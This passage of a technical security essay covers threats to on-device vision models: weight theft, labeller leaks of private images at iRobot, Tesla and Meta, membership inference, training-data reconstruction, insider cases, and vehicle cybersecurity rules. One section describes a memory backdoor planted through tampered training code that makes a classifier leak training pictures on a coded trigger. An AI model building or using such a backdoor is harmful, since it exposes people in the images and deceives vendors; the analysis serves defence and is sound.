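Stolen weights are valuable to a competitor mainly when it cannot get enough labelled pictures. Won and colleagues trained a network with the stolen architecture but fresh weights on 10% of the original pictures, and it lost 34% of the original's accuracy. When they used the same pictures to repair damaged stolen weights, the loss was only about 4%. Suppliers of liveness checks or medical classifiers therefore have much more to protect than a company that adapted a public model to recognise cats and parcels, because they train on data that outsiders cannot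 easily collect and may charge high licence fees.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that having the weights gives a thief a 4.57-fold advantage, but this depends on their assumption that the attacker can make few queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training pictures. Someone who owns the camera can show it pictures day and night. A vendor who pays for a protected area should also limit how much the device reveals, for instance by returning only a label and slowing down repeated queries. A camera that has to process live video can do this only to a limited extent.

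A vendor has to pay for protection on every camera it sells, even though a thief needs to pay for only one successful attack. If a safer chip adds $2 to the price of a camera, protecting a million cameras costs $2 million, well over the $772,040 that Sun and colleagues estimated a thief would save. Clearing the memory at start-up costs almost nothing and prevents the $10 attack. For most camera makers, clearing the memory and using ordinary file encryption are probably enough. Protection against electromagnetic probes makes sense only for a vendor whose competitors would spend weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to steal one model.

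The case is weaker when the concern is safety. Stolen weights make adversarial examples much more effective, as Zhou and colleagues showed with phone models, but a partly wrong copy may work nearly as well as an exact one. Keen Lab's researchers steered a Tesla into the wrong lane without any weights. A car may also stay on the road for 15 years with the same chip, while measuring equipment gets cheaper and attack software improves. A manufacturer can replace the weights with an update but can't change how the chip leaks them.

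## Leaked training data

A thief who obtains a vendor's training pictures can train a replacement model without stealing any weights, at a commercial loss to the vendor. Leaked pictures can also harm the people in them by showing their faces and homes to strangers. They can harm anyone who relies on the model too, because an attacker can train a surrogate on the pictures and compute adversarial examples on it, as Song and colleagues assumed when they tested DeepMTD and Sardino. These last two harms don't always occur together. A full set of road-sign photographs is ideal for training a surrogate but exposes nobody, whereas 15 photographs of a family at home can hurt the family badly but are far too few to train a model.

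### What the labellers saw

People have to label the pictures that a vision model learns from. A camera that does all its recognition on the device may therefore use a model trained on pictures that left other people's homes during development.

In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in photographs taken inside homes by test versions of the Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum cleaner. They shared at least 15 of these images in social media groups where they discussed their work. One showed a child and another a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review reported the leak in December 2022 and followed up in 2023 with *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook*. According to Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*, the images went from the testers' homes to iRobot's servers and then to Scale AI, a company that outsources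 labelling. iRobot intended both transfers, but the workers broke the rules when they shared the images on Facebook.

The testers' agreement allowed iRobot to use their images for machine learning. In it, iRobot promised to vet outside companies and bind them to confidentiality, but never said that people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests involving labelling had additional terms. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, had understood that people would label his videos, but objected that a contractor could export them. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the images.

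Reuters reported a similar problem at Tesla in April 2023, in an article republished by The National as *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023). Nine former workers said that employees had passed around customers' recordings between 2019 and 2022, including crashes and a naked man approaching a car. Some labellers had a good reason to look inside garages, because Autopilot was having trouble backing out of them, but this did not justify posting what they saw in private chats. The evidence is testimony, since Reuters could not obtain any of the recordings. Reuters also could not find out how common the practice was, and some former employees had seen only legitimate sharing. A Tesla owner sued the company the day after the Reuters report, according to *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (Mollman, 2023). US senators Markey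 and Blumenthal asked the company why its policies and technical measures had failed to prevent the sharing, in *Letter to Tesla on vehicle camera recordings*.

Tesla originally hired an outside firm, Samasource, for its labelling, but brought the work in-house because it was unhappy with the quality. The firm, now called Sama, later had workers in Nairobi label footage from Meta's smart glasses. In February 2026, they told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen people undressing and having sex in the footage. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* describes stricter controls than those reported at Tesla, but they mainly stop pictures from leaving the office.

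| | Roomba test units | Tesla cars | Meta glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the pictures | Gig workers hired through Scale AI | Tesla's own labellers and their colleagues | Sama's workers in Nairobi |
| What users had agreed to | Use for machine learning, with no mention of human viewers | Sharing clips that Tesla said it would not link to them or their car | Terms that let Meta pass AI assistant data to third parties |
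| Safeguards | Confidentiality terms for outside companies | Company policy, which managers enforced at times in public channels | Non-disclosure agreements, office cameras, a phone ban, automatic face blurring |
| What went wrong | Images reached social media | Recordings circulated in private chats, and the labelling software showed locations | Workers saw intimate footage, sometimes with visible faces |

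Most threat models for on-device vision would not have covered any of the three cases, because their attacker starts with the device or the model. Song and colleagues include a resentful or deceived employee, but that person hands over weights. The labellers already had permission to see the pictures, needed no technical skill, and often wanted only to amuse their colleagues or discuss their work. A useful threat model for labelling would assume that any labeller may copy anything on their screen. The vendor would then have to limit what each labeller can see, since encrypting pictures on their way to the labeller does not prevent this copying.

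Bystanders are harder to protect because they never agreed to be recorded. Hong (2026) reports in *'Feeding the beast'* that lawyers suing Meta extended their complaint in August 2026 to cover people whom Meta's smart glasses had recorded without their knowledge. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. According to Fox News' *Meta smart glasses privacy concerns grow*, Meta also says that pictures stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them, but bystanders have no say in what the wearer shares.

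European regulators have begun to put more of the responsibility on manufacturers. In 2023 the Dutch regulator held that Tesla owners, rather than Tesla, were legally responsible for what their parked cars recorded. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, says that device makers and AI providers can be responsible too, notably when an AI service analyses a camera image with other people in it. It adds that these companies should not rely on users to inform those people. iRobot had relied on its testers in a similar way, encouraging them to keep children out of the robot's path.

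### Was this photograph in the training set?

A model can also reveal something about its training pictures, even if the vendor stores them securely. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a photograph works out whether the vendor trained on it. This works because networks tend to be more confident about pictures they have trained on. The attacker needs to query the model and see its confidence scores, though some versions of the attack need only the predicted label. Joud and colleagues found no advantage in having the weights as well, so encrypting them does not prevent this attack.

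The strongest version, LiRA (the likelihood-ratio attack), compares the model with surrogates. The attacker trains many surrogates, half of them with the photograph and half without, and converts each one's confidence p in the correct label into a score:

φ = log( p / (1 − p) )

The scores form two bell curves, and the attacker checks under which curve the target's score is more likely. Suppose the surrogates trained on the photograph score around 6 (a confidence of 99.75%) and the others around 3 (95.3%), each with a standard deviation of 1. A target score of 5.8 is about 49 times as likely under the first curve as under the second, so the vendor probably used the photograph.

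In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue that earlier tests overstated the attack's success by targeting networks that were far too confident about their training pictures. They trained 256 surrogate models for each test and added the usual remedies for overfitting, such as rotating the training pictures and changing their colours. They also tried transfer learning, which starts from a public pretrained model. The last column below shows how often the attacker is right to say that a photograph was in the training set, assuming that one candidate in ten was.

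| Target network | Test accuracy | Training pictures found, at 0.1% false alarms | Share of positive answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original set-up | 93.6% | 10.3% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, also transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 37% |
| Traffic signs, original set-up | 98.7% | 0.27% | 23% |
| Traffic signs, less overfitting and transfer learning | 98.9% | 0.11% | 11% |

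Given 10,000 candidates, 1,000 of them from the training set, the first attack correctly identifies 103 training examples and wrongly flags 9 other candidates. The last attack identifies one and also wrongly flags 9, which is little better than guessing. These results are still optimistic for the attacker, because they assume a decision threshold set on the target's own training data. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold from the surrogates, as a real attacker would have to, the results became less reliable and varied more between targets.

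The measures that protected the training pictures left the networks at least as accurate, so accuracy is no reason for a vendor to skip them. Jebreel and Sánchez also found a warning sign that a vendor can check without running an attack, the ratio of the network's loss on new pictures to its loss on training pictures. It was 71 for the most exposed CIFAR-10 network and 1.36 for the best protected one.

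Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, go further and call membership inference a weak threat. They reviewed 13 attacks and found none that was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate network without much overfitting. Their limit on computation seems too strict for small vision models, because it treats any attack that needs two or more extra models as impractical. Judging by DeepMTD's training times, a car's own computer could train 256 small sign-reading models in about 16 hours. They also require at least 95% precision, although someone looking for a person to blackmail might act on much weaker evidence.

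Membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a model was trained on a particular photograph, is a minor threat to most vision products, mainly because the attacker must already have the photograph. Learning that a doorbell company trained on it tells the attacker little more. The attack matters more when being in the dataset reveals something about a person, as when every photograph comes from patients at a skin cancer clinic.

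### Recovering pictures from the model

Model inversion does not require the photograph. In a common form, the attacker picks a class c and searches for the input that the model scores most highly for it:

maximise over x: Z_c(x) − λ R(x)

Z_c is the score for class c, and R penalises pictures that look unnatural. An attacker with the weights can follow gradients, while one with only the scores has to make many queries. If each class is one person, as in a face recogniser, the result may resemble that person, but for a class such as "car" the attacker gets at best a typical car. This fits with what Guyomard and colleagues found when they tried and failed to recover pictures from SafetyCore, whose categories were broad.

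Joud and colleagues describe a physical attack in which researchers recovered images of handwritten digits from a chip's power draw. Like other attacks on a chip's emissions, it exposes the images the device is processing but not its training images.

Reconstruction from weights aims at the actual training pictures and needs the whole model. The method uses a trace that training leaves behind. For certain networks that separate two classes, long training brings the weights θ close to a combination of gradients at the pictures nearest the boundary:

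θ = λ_1 y_1 ∇f(x_1) + λ_2 y_2 ∇f(x_2) + …

Here y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the picture's class, and λ_i measures how much the picture counts. The attacker knows θ and searches for pictures that satisfy the equation. In a test with 100 training examples, *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) found that the reconstructions improved as the network got wider.

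However, *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) shows how to construct other sets of pictures that satisfy the attacker's equation as well as the real ones do. When the search started far from the real data, the results also ended up further away. An attacker therefore needs a good idea of what the pictures look like, and without it may recover a plausible face that belongs to nobody.

In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek (2025) describes an attacker who knows the kind of data the vendor used and trains a second network to reconstruct a classifier's training examples from its weights. The attack succeeded against classifiers that had started from a pretrained model and then trained on a small dataset. Transfer learning had protected the networks that Jebreel and Sánchez tested, but those were trained on tens of thousands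 of pictures. A small dataset leaves a clearer mark on the weights. By that reasoning, a doorbell that learns to recognise one household from a few photographs would be riskier than a sign reader trained on 34,799 pictures.

### A classifier that stores its training pictures

All these attacks exploit traces that the vendor left by accident. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker plants them. The attacker can tamper with the training code or data but cannot copy the images out of the company, perhaps because it monitors data exports. The attacker could be an insider, or an outsider who has altered a public software library that the vendor uses.

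The tampered code trains the model to do a second task alongside its normal one. When the model receives a coded pattern, it outputs part of a training picture. A classifier with 100 classes returns 100 numbers, which the attacker reads as a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in one colour channel. The attacker collects the patches after the product ships. One CIFAR-100 picture takes 27 queries, so at 30 queries a second, 5,000 pictures would take about 75 minutes.

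Luzon and colleagues scored how closely the recovered pictures matched the originals, with 1 meaning identical. The table shows their scores for CIFAR-100.

| Network | Pictures stored | Similarity to the originals | Accuracy without and with the hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 2,000 | 0.977 | 71.4% and 61.9% |
| Vision transformer | 5,000 | 0.915 | 71.4% and 62.2% |
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | 200 | 0.719 | 65.2% and 63.3% |
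| Small convolutional network | 100 | 0.827 | 61.1% and 61.5% |

A vision transformer that recognised 400 people's faces stored 5,000 pictures and lost about 9 points of accuracy. A model that outlined tumours in brain scans stored its entire training set of about 3,000 scans, and its performance fell by 4.2%. The tumour model was especially suited to the attack because it normally outputs images.

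A 9-point drop in accuracy should alarm a vendor who knows what accuracy to expect, but a vendor training its first model may have nothing to compare it with. The convolutional networks lost much less accuracy and stored far fewer pictures. Many edge devices use convolutional networks, so a few hundred pictures is a more realistic estimate of what an attacker could recover from them. That is too few to train a surrogate, but the leak could be devastating for the people in the pictures.

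Luzon and colleagues assume the attacker can only query the model. They set aside an earlier method that recovers stored pictures by running the model backwards, because it needs the weights. When the model runs on a phone or camera, an attacker can get the weights fairly easily.

One proposed defense detects the attack by checking whether inputs or outputs have unusual entropy, and it caught both trigger designs it was tested on almost perfectly. The check suits a server, but on a device the attacker can copy the model and run it without the check. Hiding the scores and returning only a label would fail for the same reason if the attacker can extract the model.

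### Keeping the pictures off the device

Joud and colleagues noted in 2021 that embedded devices mostly ran finished models, because training took too much computing power. The training pictures could therefore stay with the manufacturer. DeepMTD makes variants of its network in the car, so the car needs training pictures too. Making a variant involves randomly changing the weights, which damages what the network has learned. The car can repair this damage only by running labelled pictures through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights.

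Encrypting the stored pictures gives limited protection, because the processor has to decrypt them for every pass through the data. The 34,799 traffic signs occupy about 107 MB at 32 by 32 pixels, roughly ten times the protected memory that *DarkneTZ* had. The dataset is also identical in every car, so opening one unit exposes all of it, just as it would expose a static model, and updating the model later does not make the pictures secret again.

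Vendors can put different models on different devices without storing training pictures on them. Sardino's generator, variants made at the factory, and the two phone defences, VeilNN and BMO, all work this way.

Shipping fewer pictures is a compromise, because every buyer would still receive some of them. Won and colleagues repaired damaged weights with a tenth of the original pictures and lost a little accuracy. DeepMTD also repairs a damaged copy, so a tenth of its pictures might be enough, though the variants could become more alike. Training a whole model on a smaller set carries a different risk, since Maciazek's results suggest that each remaining picture may become easier to reconstruct.

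Synthetic pictures made with computer graphics can show a street scene without photographing anyone, which keeps real people out of the dataset altogether. An image generator trained on real photographs is less safe because, as Luzon and colleagues note, researchers have extracted training pictures from such models. Synthetic pictures also do nothing about the second harm, since any that are good enough to train the car's sign reader are good enough to train an attacker's surrogate.

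### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. Training must be partly random. For any two datasets that differ in one picture, and any set S of possible models, it requires

P(first dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(second dataset gives a model in S) + δ.

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is tiny. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each picture's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. The cap keeps any single picture from having much influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

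Differential privacy's guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false alarms can identify at most about 0.27% of the training pictures (e × 0.1%). At ε = 8, the same formula gives 298%, which is no limit at that false alarm rate. Jebreel and Sánchez regard ε of 1 or less as meaningful. The LiRA attack identified 0.52% of the training pictures for their best ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which lost no accuracy, but that figure holds only for the attacks they tried.

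The accuracy lost to differential privacy depends largely on the size of the dataset. The noise in each training step is the same whether 50 or 5,000 pictures contribute to it, so with 5,000 the useful signal can be a hundred times stronger relative to the noise. Maciazek cites earlier work in which differential privacy blocked reconstruction with little or no loss of accuracy on large datasets, but he found that on small ones it stopped his attack only by severely damaging the classifier. The loss is therefore greatest where reconstruction is the greatest danger. Joud and colleagues report unacceptable losses at the level of privacy needed to stop membership inference, and Jebreel and colleagues think the loss is often unjustified because that attack is so weak. Their argument is convincing for a sign reader trained on public photographs, but it does not settle whether to use differential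 privacy for a small face recogniser, where the threat is reconstruction.

The formula's limit also applies to each picture separately, so it is weaker for a person who appears in several. For someone in ten training photographs, the limit rises from e^ε to e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 at ε = 1 and practically worthless. A vendor with home camera footage would have to group the pictures by household and protect each group as one record, which needs more noise.

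### Controls on labellers and training code

Differential privacy does not help against labellers, who see the pictures before training starts. Sama's phone ban and office cameras make it harder to carry pictures out, and the workers' accounts describe what they saw, not images they had taken home. A vendor could also show labellers less of each picture. If a labeller has to mark a garden hose, the software can crop the picture around it, blur faces and remove the location. A former Meta employee said that blurring sometimes fails in poor light, and cropping reduces accuracy if the labeller needs the surroundings to recognise the object. Logging who opened or exported each picture would not have prevented the Tesla chats, but would have made it possible to trace them.

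Secrecy rules can keep problems hidden from users, who learned about the Meta footage only because workers spoke to journalists. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and that 1,108 workers received six days' notice. Other labellers may conclude that they will lose their jobs if they report a problem, so a vendor that wants to hear about failures needs to give contractors a safe way to report them.

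Training code needs different controls, because someone may plant a memory backdoor without ever looking at a picture. Vendors can pin the exact versions of outside libraries, train a comparison model with a separately written loss function, and require a second engineer to review code changes. The comparison would expose the vision transformer's nine-point drop in accuracy. It would probably miss the backdoor in the small convolutional network with 100 stored pictures, because that network's accuracy did not fall, so the code review has to catch it.

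## Insiders at car makers and the UN rules on vehicle security

Labellers who shared customers' pictures had permission to see them, and engineers have the same kind of access to source code and sometimes to finished models. Someone who can open the folder with the weights at headquarters doesn't need the voltage faults that researchers used on Tesla's Autopilot computer. Courts in the United States and Germany have dealt with several such insiders, and with one man who tried to recruit an employee.

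### The $1 million offer at Tesla

Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, entered the United States on a tourist visa in the summer of 2020 to recruit an employee of a company in Nevada. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), he promised the employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network so that he and his associates could copy data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. The department did not name the company, but Elon Musk acknowledged that it was Tesla.

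The plotters spent about six weeks trying to recruit the employee. Fortune (2020) reports that Kriuchkov had met him years earlier, wrote to him on WhatsApp in July, and then drove to Nevada in a rented car. The plotters hoped to extort $4 million. They planned to distract Tesla by flooding its systems with junk traffic while a second intrusion took the data.

The plan failed because the employee told Tesla about the offer and Tesla called the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The plea agreement, which The Record obtained, provided for four to ten months in prison and $14,824.88 in restitution to Tesla. In May 2021 a judge sentenced Kriuchkov to the roughly nine months he had already spent in custody, followed by deportation. Al Jazeera's *US to deport Russian man who tried to hack Tesla* gives the bribe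 as $500,000, half the figure in the original complaint.

The plotters targeted the network of Tesla's battery plant and wanted any data that Tesla would pay to keep private. Prosecutors did not accuse them of seeking Autopilot's weights or training images. The case is good evidence that criminals will offer a lot of money for an employee's access to a car maker, but not that anyone has tried to buy a vision model.

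### Parking code that went from Valeo to Nvidia

Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, had long sold parking-assistance software along with its ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance by echo. In 2020 Mercedes-Benz hired Nvidia to write the software for a new system and kept Valeo only for the ultrasonic hardware. Mohammad Moniruzzaman, a Valeo engineer, later joined Nvidia and worked on the same project.

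According to Valeo's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2023), Moniruzzaman copied the company's entire source code for parking and driving assistance on 13 April 2021, more than 27,000 files totalling over 6 GB. He also took documents that explained the code. Valeo says it encrypted its laptops, blocked USB sticks and gave access to code only to those who worked on it. Its system also blocked transfers out of shared folders, but it only warned employees who shared files from their own work folders. Moniruzzaman allegedly gave his private account access to his own work folder and removed that access 17 minutes later.

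Valeo found out by chance in March 2022, when the former employee shared his screen with his old colleagues during a video call about the Mercedes project. When he minimised his presentation, Valeo's code was open behind it in a folder called "ValeoDocs", and one of the Valeo engineers took a screenshot. Valeo then audited its systems and found the copying, almost 11 months after it had happened.

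German police searched his home in May 2022, and Nvidia then suspended him. Nvidia dismissed him in March 2023, and a German court convicted him in September 2023 of unlawfully acquiring, using and disclosing trade secrets.

It is much less clear whether Nvidia benefited. Valeo lost a first suit against Nvidia in Germany because it had not shown that Nvidia possessed its secrets, and it withdrew a second after a neutral expert submitted a report. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), dismissed parts of a third suit but found Valeo's circumstantial evidence strong enough to leave the central question to a jury. Nvidia said it had removed all of Moniruzzaman's work. Valeo replied that Nvidia had kept old versions of his code where its engineers could read them, and had improved suspiciously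 fast after failures in March 2023. The companies settled on undisclosed terms before trial, in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

The case concerns driving perception but not machine vision in the narrow sense. The stolen code interpreted ultrasonic echoes, combined sensor data into a map, measured parking spaces and handled emergency braking. The losses Valeo reports are source code and documents, not weights or training images.

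The dispute over Nvidia's clean-up would have been harder to settle if the engineer had taken training pictures. Programmers can find the lines a colleague wrote and delete them, although Valeo disputes that Nvidia found them all. In a network trained partly on stolen pictures, every picture has influenced many of the weights, so its effect can't be deleted in the same way. Nvidia would have had to go back to a version from before the theft and train it again without the stolen pictures.

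### Three prosecutions over Apple's car project

Apple's abandoned car project led to charges against three former employees. Xiaolang Zhang resigned in April 2018, saying he needed to be near his ailing mother in China. He had taken a confidential 25-page document with circuit-board designs, according to JURIST's *Former Apple engineer pleads guilty to stealing self-driving car trade secrets* (2022). Laboratory cameras had also recorded him removing circuit boards and a server, Fortune (2022) reports. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received 120 days in prison. He also had to pay $146,984 in restitution, according to Neowin. The charge he admitted concerned the circuit-board designs and did not involve weights or training data.

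In 2019 prosecutors charged Jizhong Chen with trying to take the project's manuals, schematics, diagrams and photographs to China, according to The Verge. He had no trial date in August 2022. These also describe the car and its parts, not a trained model.

Weibao Wang worked on the project's software, so his case is the one most likely to involve a model. *USA v. Wang* (2023), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, summarises the case. Wang secretly accepted a job with a competitor based in China and left Apple four months later, in April 2018. The following month Apple reviewed its access logs and found that he had opened large volumes of confidential data shortly before leaving. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets* describes the material as technology related to autonomous systems. That description is too general to tell whether the material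 included weights or labelled pictures, and prosecutors still have to prove the accusations in the indictment.

About 2,700 of the 5,000 employees who knew about Apple's project had access to its sensitive data, so a threat model that includes insiders has to cover everyone with that access.

### Insider abuse in UN Regulation No. 155

A car maker needs an authority to approve a new model's cybersecurity before selling it in a country that applies UN Regulation No. 155. The current text, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires the maker to first obtain a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its security management. The maker must then assess the risks for each type of vehicle, covering every threat in the regulation's Annex 5. If it leaves one out, the authority must refuse approval.

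Annex 5 therefore works as a minimum threat model. A maker may conclude that one of its threats is minor, but may not exclude it without examination, as academic papers can. Six groups of entries bear on stolen models and insiders:

| Entry | Threat | Mitigation the annex assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 3.1 | Staff abuse their privileges on back-end servers | Controls that minimise the risk of insider attack |
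| 15.1 | Someone tricks an owner, operator or maintenance engineer into loading malware or enabling an attack | Access limited to what each role needs |
| 15.2 | People do not follow security procedures | Defined procedures, with logging of access to security functions |
| 19.1 | Someone extracts copyrighted or proprietary software from the vehicle | Access control |
| 19.3 | Someone extracts cryptographic keys from the vehicle | Secure key storage |
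| 28.2 | Debug ports or developer passwords remain in the finished product | Good development practice and security testing |

None of the entries mentions a trained network. Weights fit best under 19.1, which the annex labels "product piracy". A maker that reads this label narrowly, as referring to commercial loss, could overlook a thief who wants to use the weights to fool other people's cars.

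The insider entries cover less than their wording suggests, because they appear under threats to servers "related to vehicles in the field". That category clearly includes a server that sends updates to cars, but probably not the supplier's code repository from which Moniruzzaman copied, or the computer on which engineers train next year's model. Other provisions partly close this gap by requiring the maker to manage risks from its suppliers, consider any other relevant risk, and run its security management during development as well as after the sale. A conscientious maker would therefore include its training servers, but a less careful one could assess only the update server and say that it had covered insiders.

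The mitigation for insider abuse gives little guidance either, since it amounts to applying controls that reduce insider abuse. The entries on least privilege and logging are more concrete, but the annex lists them as mitigations for mistakes by honest people.

Authorities check the maker's documents and test sample vehicles. UNECE tells them to focus on the risks that the maker's own assessment rated high, so the maker's ratings influence what they examine.

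### The ISO/SAE 21434 point table

Most makers rate these risks with ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard. An assessment rates the harm an attack would cause from negligible to severe and the attack's feasibility from very low to high, then combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

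The standard suggests three ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, gives points for five things an attacker needs. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
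| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less is rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Published versions of the table give different points for time. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) has the same points for the other four factors and the same four ranges, but it gives 0 points for a week, 1 for a month, 4 for six months, 10 for three years and 19 for ten years. Both papers cite the 2021 edition of the standard. An attack that takes five months gets 4 points in this version and 17 in the other, a difference large enough to move it by two ratings.

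### One set of weights and three routes to it

If a maker installs the same vision network in every car and encrypts the weights, as Tesla does on Hardware 4, a thief could get the weights by opening a car, breaking into the maker's computer systems, or working for the maker. The table scores these routes using plausible estimates. It scores the first route twice because repeating a published method takes less time than developing it.

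| | Bought car, first thief | Bought car, later thief | Network breach | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Five months: 17 | Three weeks: 4 | Three weeks: 4 | An afternoon: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
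| Total | 27 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Medium | High |
| With the time points of Röttgermann and colleagues | 14, medium | 11, high | 14, medium | 11, high |

A thief who buys the car has unlimited opportunity, because nobody can interrupt an owner at home. The five months roughly match the time the TU Berlin researchers spent tuning their equipment on Tesla's Hardware 3. Breier and Hou count voltage-glitching tools as specialised equipment, even though the tools can cost very little. They give a score of 8 to a later attacker who only repeats such a glitch. The score of 14 in the table includes the extra work of getting from a broken start-up check to usable weights.

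The intruder on the network has to learn which server holds the model and copy it unnoticed. Three weeks is a guess, and the rating depends heavily on it. If the breach took five weeks, the time score would rise from 4 to 17 and the total from 17 to 30, which would make the attack feasibility rating very low.

The insider's score depends on how the assessor interprets knowledge. The location and format of the release model are confidential, which is worth 7 points, but the insider already knows them. An assessor who counted only what the insider still has to find out would give 0 points, for a total of 4. If the company classed the same facts as strictly confidential, its assessor would give 11, for a total of 15 and a medium rating. Keeping the facts from everyone else would then make the company seem safer from its own engineers.

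When several routes lead to the same harm, the standard suggests, as an example, using the highest rating. In the table, the insider route has the highest rating, so the whole threat is rated high and would be even with a perfect defence against voltage faults. Breier and Hou recommend treating the easier route first and then rating the harder one again. That is a sensible order, but the highest rating is a poor measure of the total danger. If an insider and a hardware thief each had a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year, the combined chance would be about 4%, and closing either route would halve it.

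### Who bears the harm

The other half of the calculation is harm, which ISO/SAE 21434 rates for road users in terms of safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy. Röttgermann and colleagues point out that financial impact in the standard means impact on the road user. Stolen weights cost the maker money, not the driver, so on a strict reading the harm is negligible and the risk value is 1 however easy the theft is.

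A maker can avoid this by adding its own losses as a category, which the standard allows, or by assessing what the thief might do next, such as computing a sticker that makes cars misread a sign. If the assessors judged that harm to be major, the risk matrix in *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) would give a value of 4 for the insider, 3 for both the network breach and the later car thief, and 1 for the first car thief.

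That paper also used the point table to score published attacks on car cameras. It gave 11 points for knowledge to an attack that needs the full model (white-box), 5 to a grey-box attack and 0 to a black-box attack. It left out time and based the window of opportunity on the attacker's distance from the camera. A white-box sticker attack that an expert (6) computes with standard equipment (0) and that works from a few metres away (1) scores 18 in total, which is medium feasibility. If somebody leaks the weights, the knowledge becomes public and scores 0, so the total drops to 7, which is high feasibility.

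Assessors who rate the theft and the sticker separately will miss this connection. Breier and Hou would rate knowledge as public from the start, unless evidence shows that an attacker needs controlled information that a purchased unit cannot provide. For a static model, this leads to DeepMTD's assumption that the attacker already has the factory weights. The resulting rating of 7 probably makes the sticker attack look easier than it is, since published stickers mostly failed on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

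### One theft for the whole fleet

The five factors measure the effort one theft takes, not how many cars it affects. If the chips are equally resistant, the first theft scores 27 whether the maker uses a static model or gives each car its own weights.

Breier and Hou propose a separate check for this. They ask whether the stolen item is the same on other units, or whether the attack disables something that other protections depend on, such as the check at start-up. If either is true and the harm is major or severe, the maker needs test results from production-like hardware before it may claim any resistance. A supplier's description of its countermeasures is not enough. Until it has those results, the maker must use the score for a later attacker who repeats known methods. In the example, that raises the rating for the bought car from very low to medium. Their reason is that published methods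 reach more people over a car's lifetime.

Their rule matters most for makers that use the standard's two simpler methods. One of these rates feasibility by how the attacker reaches the target and gives "very low" to anything that requires physical access. The other uses a formula from CVSS, a general scoring system for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

The four factors stand for the route of attack, its complexity, the privileges it requires, and whether a victim has to take part. For physical access V is 0.20, and the highest values of the others are 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. E therefore cannot exceed 0.91, and the standard rates anything up to 1.05 as very low. With either method, a chip with an open debug port scores the same as one that resists every known attack. A maker could honestly report, without having looked at the chip, that theft from its cars is barely feasible.

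### Rating a bribe

The table doesn't account for money or loyalty. Kriuchkov's plot took six weeks (17), needed someone who could write the malware (6) and some inside knowledge (3), had a moderate opportunity (4) and used ordinary equipment (0). The total is 30, a feasibility rating of very low. On the time scale of Röttgermann and colleagues, the total is 17, or medium. The plot failed because the employee refused, which neither score reflects. Had he agreed, the outsiders would have been in much the same position as the insider who scores 11.

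A simple calculation shows what the table leaves out. If each of n employees with access would sell it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would sell is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

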